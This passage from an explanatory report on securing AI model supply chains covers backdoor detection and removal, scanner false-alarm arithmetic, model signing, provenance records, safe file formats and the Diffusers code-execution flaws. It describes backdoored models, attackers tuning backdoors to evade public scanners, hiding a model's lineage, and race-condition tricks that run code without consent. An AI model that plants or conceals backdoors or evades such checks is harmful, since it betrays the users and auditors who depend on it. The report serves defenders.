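Later work using latent adversarial training has had more success. This method disturbs the model's internal activations, rather than its prompt, to elicit harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The defender does not need to find the trigger, because a suitable disturbance can have a similar effect inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version, in which the defender specifies the behaviour to suppress, improved backdoor removal in the models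 tested. The tests did not cover backdoors built to resist the method.

*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The defender can then use the trigger to repair the model or filter its inputs. An attacker who expected this could try to train the model to output a false trigger, so the defender would need to test any trigger the model gives.

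TrojAI's final report describes the complete removal of backdoors as still unsolved. A defender can show that a known trigger no longer works, but that does not rule out other triggers.

### Why most alarms on a hub would be false

Suppose a hub holds a million models and 100 have backdoors. Its scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| | Backdoored | Clean |
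|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one clean model in 11,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing roughly 33,000 clean models with no false alarms. Microsoft's test had 13 clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them.

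A second test would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, 81 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones would fail both, so nearly half the models that failed both would be backdoored. But the mistakes probably would not be independent, because a clean model with a natural weakness could easily fail both tests.

A detector may also correctly find a backdoor that isn't an attack. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes publishers using backdoors for harmless purposes, such as making a model identify its maker when it receives a secret phrase. A hub should therefore examine a flagged model more closely rather than remove it automatically. Methods that reconstruct a trigger are especially useful for this, because a reviewer can try the trigger and see what the model does.

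### Auditing one important model

The bank has only one model to check, so it can spend days on it and combine several methods. It also knows that an attacker would want bad loans approved, so it can search for inputs that cause this. The bank could not look for an unusual class, as Neural Cleanse does, because its model has only two possible decisions. It could instead compare the smallest change that flips the model's decisions with the smallest change that does so in similar models it trusts.

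The meaning of an alarm also depends on how suspicious the model was to begin with. Suppose the bank has reason to think there is a 10% chance that its model has a backdoor, perhaps because the volunteer's account had been stolen. With the same scanner, an alarm would raise that chance to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%.

If the scanner found nothing, the chance would fall to about 1%.

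A clean result is no longer reassuring if the attacker has prepared for the scanner. An attacker who targets one bank has good reason to prepare, and can practise against any publicly available scanner. If this reduced the detection rate to zero, as it did for the statistic used to read triggers from weights, a clean result would leave the chance of a backdoor unchanged at about 10%.

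## Signatures, provenance records and safe file formats

A bank that cannot rule out a backdoor by examining its model can still try to verify who made the model and whether anyone has changed it since. Cryptography makes both checks reliable when the files arrive exactly as their maker released them. Many models arrive after somebody else has converted, merged or retrained them, and the available methods work much less well for these models.

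### From the developer's key to the user's check

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, so the hash of a 54-gigabyte model fits in 64 hexadecimal characters. If someone changes a single weight, about half of those bits change, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same hash.

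An attacker who can replace a model on a web page can usually also replace the hash shown next to it. A digital signature prevents this, because only someone with the secret key can sign the new hash. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard for signing models. Under the standard, one signature covers all of a model's files, whatever their size or format (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

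Developers can use the standard with keys they already have or with Sigstore, a service that saves them from having to look after a key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the second option, which works like this:

1. The developer's software calculates a hash of every file, including the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template.
2. It writes the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
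3. It creates a new pair of keys, and the developer logs in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that account and expires soon afterwards.
4. The software signs the manifest with the private key, which it can then throw away.
5. It records the signature and certificate in a public log and stores them, with proof of the log entry, in a separate file beside the model.
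6. The user's software recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the log entry and whether the certificate names the developer the user expected.

The private key is hard to steal because it exists only briefly. A dishonest employee, or someone who takes over the developer's account, could still sign models in the developer's name. These signatures would appear in the public log, but the company would have to watch the log to notice them.

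### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed a set of files, and that the user's copy matches those files exactly. If an attacker altered a weight or a chat template between the laboratory and the bank, the check would fail.

The signature proves nothing about what happened before signing. If an outsider poisoned the laboratory's training data, the laboratory would unknowingly sign a backdoored model. The signature protects the bank against most people who handle the model after release, but not against the laboratory or anyone who influenced the model's training.

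The user also has to know whose signature to expect. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded an altered model under a misspelt version of EleutherAI's name, and they could have signed it under that name with a valid signature. The user therefore has to supply the expected identity when checking a model with the model-signing software. If a hub showed only a "signed" badge, users would lose much of this protection.

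An attacker can also leave out the signature, so users are protected only if they refuse unsigned models. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, and bits can flip in memory after the check. Sigstore lets users check signatures themselves or rely on the hub to do it. Relying on the hub is easier, but an intruder who controlled the hub could display a false result.

### Records of data and training

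A provenance record covers some of what happened before signing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists each data source's version, origin and hash, how much text it contributed, and how the developer processed it. Developers often mix sources in fixed proportions, such as 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums. The coalition wants them to record these proportions cryptographically too, because someone could bias a model by changing them without altering any document. It also recommends signing the saved copies of a model between training stages and checking each signature before the next stage begins.

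A list of hashes for billions of documents would be unwieldy. In an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the body that sets internet standards, Sharif suggests signing a single hash that covers the whole collection. The method, called a Merkle tree, hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one is left. To prove that a document is in the collection, the developer supplies only one hash from each level. A billion documents make about 30 levels, so the proof is less than a kilobyte.

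After an attack, investigators could use such a record to show that a poisoned page was in the data. But the signature proves only that the laboratory made the claim. The laboratory could have trained on different data, or used the right data with rigged random numbers, as in the random-feature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed.

An AI bill of materials is a broader list of the models, datasets and software that make up a system. If someone later finds a flaw in a base model, a company with such a list can quickly tell which of its systems use that model. The list will have gaps if suppliers provide incomplete information.

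### Evidence of what a machine is running

A bank that rents a server, or pays for access to a model it never downloads, cannot hash the files itself. Some processors can provide evidence instead, through hardware attestation. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes where later software cannot change them. The bank sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, with a key built in by the manufacturer. The random number stops a dishonest operator from reusing an old report. The bank checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects.

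The report covers the model only if the software hashes the weights while loading them and includes the hash. It would also have to cover the system prompt to reveal a change like the one at xAI. The bank still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The report describes what the machine loaded, so it would not reveal a weight that changed in memory later.

### How a quantised or merged copy breaks the chain

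When the volunteer quantises the laboratory's signed model, the hash changes, so the laboratory's signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the new file, but nothing cryptographic connects it to the original, and a false claim about which model it came from would look as convincing as a true one.

Hugging Face (2026) reported that individuals and small groups who quantise, adapt and redistribute models now strongly influence what ordinary users can run. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

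Sharif proposes a signed record of each quantisation. To be useful, the record would have to include the hashes of the original and the copy, the software version and all the settings. If the conversion involves no randomness, anyone with the original could then repeat it and compare the hashes. A merge could be checked the same way if the record included the hashes and proportions of all the parent models. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time. Repeating it would also require the training data, and the bank could not publish its customers' loan applications.

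Repeating the conversion would prove that the volunteer added nothing, but it would not expose a backdoor like the one Egashira and colleagues planted in the original weights.

### Inferring a model's parent from its weights

When there is no record, the weights themselves can reveal a relationship. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns from each of two models and calculate the correlation *r* between matching entries. If the models trained separately and the entries vary independently, *r* will typically differ from zero by only about

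1/√(4,096 × 4,096) = 1/4,096 ≈ 0.00024.

A correlation of 0.01 is about 40 times larger than chance normally produces. Fine-tuned and quantised copies usually have a correlation with their parent close to 1, because most of their weights have hardly changed.

Correlation cannot show which of the two models came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* suggests using the number of unusually large weights, which tends to rise during general training and fall during specialised training. *Witness Overlap* (2026) also tries to determine which model came first, within families of open models. A tester without access to the weights can compare the models' answers, as in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, because a derived model tends to agree with its parent more often than an unrelated model does.

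These tests could help fill in missing family records, which is also the aim of *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). After someone found a flaw in a base model, a hub could use the tests to look for derivatives whose uploaders had not named a parent. But someone can hide a model's origin from a simple comparison by reordering and rescaling the weights, as Tan and colleagues' defence does, so that matching entries no longer line up. Comparing weights may also fail to link a distilled student to its teacher.

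A close match also doesn't show that a copy is safe. A backdoor can be a very small change, so a tampered copy may resemble its parent as closely as an untampered one does.

### File formats that carry no code

Safetensors, a file format Hugging Face introduced in 2022, prevents a weight file from running code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes its layout as a simple header followed by data. The header gives the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, and the rest of the file contains only the numbers. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent security audits have examined the format.

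The protection from a safe file format applies only to the file that uses it. The weights inside can still contain a backdoor, and the architecture code, configuration and chat template are separate files. Many repositories also keep an old pickle file next to the safe one, and some programs may still load it.

A format that describes a whole model, including unusual layers, is harder to make safe. The Keras format, for example, stores the model's structure as JSON, a plain-text data format, but the loading software turns this text into working parts of a program. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, a library for sharing simpler models. All six let a model file run code despite settings or checks meant to prevent it.

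In one case, Keras ignored its "safe mode" without warning when the user loaded an older type of file. Google's security team at first declined to treat this as a flaw, saying it did not consider safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. The Keras developers later fixed it. Hugging Face's scanners labelled two of the malicious Skops files "Safe", even though none of the scanners supported that format.

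People who need an old pickle file can use a restricted loader, which allows only approved functions. PyTorch now uses one by default, but Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained a model that this loader would reject. Some libraries respond by switching the protection off. The team's tool, PickleBall, works out from each library's source code which functions its models should need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. It does not stop an attacker from combining approved functions in a harmful way.

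### How a check in the wrong place failed in Diffusers

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, gets about 7 million downloads a month. It is supposed to run a repository's own Python code only if the user has agreed to it, but *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes three flaws that let a repository run its code without that agreement.

Diffusers loaded a model in two phases. It first downloaded the files and checked whether the repository wanted to run its own code. It then read the configuration again from the disk, looked for the code and ran it. The second phase had no check of its own, so any code that the first phase missed could run without permission. There were several ways to make it miss something:

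- **CVE-2026-44827.** The two phases used different rules to recognise custom code. An attacker could give a file a name that only the second phase recognised.
- **CVE-2026-45804.** The library requested the configuration and the remaining files separately, about 0.3 seconds apart. If the attacker changed the repository in between, the library checked the old configuration but used the new one.
- **CVE-2026-44513.** GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, explains that the check was part of the download function. A user who loaded a model already on the disk never reached it. It also missed code from a second repository, because it looked only at the first one's list of files.

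Only CVE-2026-45804 depends on precise timing. An attacker could not reliably hit a particular victim, but might catch some users of a popular model. If a model had 100,000 first-time downloads a day, spread evenly, an average of about 0.35 would fall within any 0.3-second period, so the attacker would need to change the repository about three times for each victim.

Requesting one exact version of the model would have prevented this attack, because both requests would have returned files from the same version. It would not have stopped the other attacks, since the hidden code could have been part of that version. Signatures would have helped only by showing who supplied the code. A user who downloaded a model, verified its signature and then loaded it from disk would still have skipped the check on custom code.

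Diffusers version 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, runs the check when it loads the code. GCVE listed no known attacks using CVE-2026-44513 when it published the flaw in May. Zaban and Shani also found a similar problem in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. An attacker could replace code that the user had already agreed to run, and the library printed a warning but ran the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

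### How many models are signed, safely stored or documented

A current figure for the share of public models that are signed is hard to find. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, but it predates the OpenSSF standard. Adoption has so far come mainly from large companies. NVIDIA signs every model in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF describes an experiment in which users of Kaggle, Google's hub, could verify signatures on the site. A count of signatures can also mislead, because a platform may sign uploads automatically. Such a signature shows that the file passed through the platform, but not that the developer approved it.

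Estimates of how widely each file format is used depend heavily on which models a study includes. Laufer and colleagues found that only 6.6% of all models released with weights used safetensors. Kellas and colleagues looked only at repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these contained a pickle file and 21% contained no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Popular models therefore seem much more likely to offer a safe format, though many still include the unsafe one.

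*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) helps explain this. It attributes 95.7% of the adoptions it studied to Hugging Face's automated conversion tool, and reports that 98.7% of repositories kept their old PyTorch files afterwards. Converting a model also does not convert the models already derived from it. Nguyen and colleagues found that only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from the popular sentiment classifier had moved to safetensors.

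Records of which model an upload was built from are equally patchy. In the same study of 16,977 models flagged by a scanner, 22.2% named a base model. Flagged models are not a representative sample, but this is close to the earlier estimate that fewer than 30% of uploaders on the hub name one.

### What developers check, and what they believe

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how other programs use the flagged models, and found references to 3,757 of them in 5,040 public code repositories. They then analysed 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns in the code around the model's name. None of the patterns involved checking the model's origin or trying to make it safe. Some programs explicitly allowed the repository's own code to run in the same line that loaded the flagged model.

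This is strong evidence that such checks are not a normal part of the code, but it does not prove that nobody checked. A company might verify a model before copying it to an internal server, which the analysis would not detect. The method was also designed to find common patterns, so it could miss a few careful developers.

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models. The researchers showed each person short programs that differed in one security setting and asked how comfortable they would be running them.

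| Setting | Average comfort, out of 10 | People worried about hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, full loading | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights only | 7.0 | 13 |

Safe mode reassured people more than the weights-only setting did, perhaps partly because of its name, even though Google's security team had warned against relying on it. Of the 53 people, 39 would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that used scanners. The team recruited this small group through social media and personal contacts, so these figures may not hold for developers in general.

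### Official guidance and law

The guidance that NCSC New Zealand issued with agencies in other countries, including Britain's NCSC and the US National Security Agency, covers most of the measures in this section. It advises organisations to keep an AI bill of materials, put security requirements in contracts, isolate and test outside data, and verify hashes or signatures. It also recommends safe formats and weights-only loading, and says these rarely have significant downsides. That claim is optimistic for older models, because PyTorch's restricted loader rejects many popular pickle files.

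The agencies let each organisation decide which measures to adopt based on its own risk assessment. The Coalition for Secure AI's guide is also voluntary. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a classification of attacks that includes data poisoning and model poisoning, and the joint guidance lists NIST's codes beside the risks it describes. The classification helps organisations describe threats consistently but does not require them to act.

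Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Article 15 would cover a model that judges personal loan applications.

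Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models with what the Act calls systemic risk have had a separate duty to adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on.

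Neither duty specifies a signature standard, a format for provenance records or an acceptable error rate for a backdoor test. European standards bodies are meant to supply more detail for high-risk systems. A bank that puts its own loan model into service would normally count as the provider, so it would have to meet Article 15 even if it had started from a stranger's quantised copy. It would have to decide for itself whether the stranger's valid signature, a scan and its own tests were enough.
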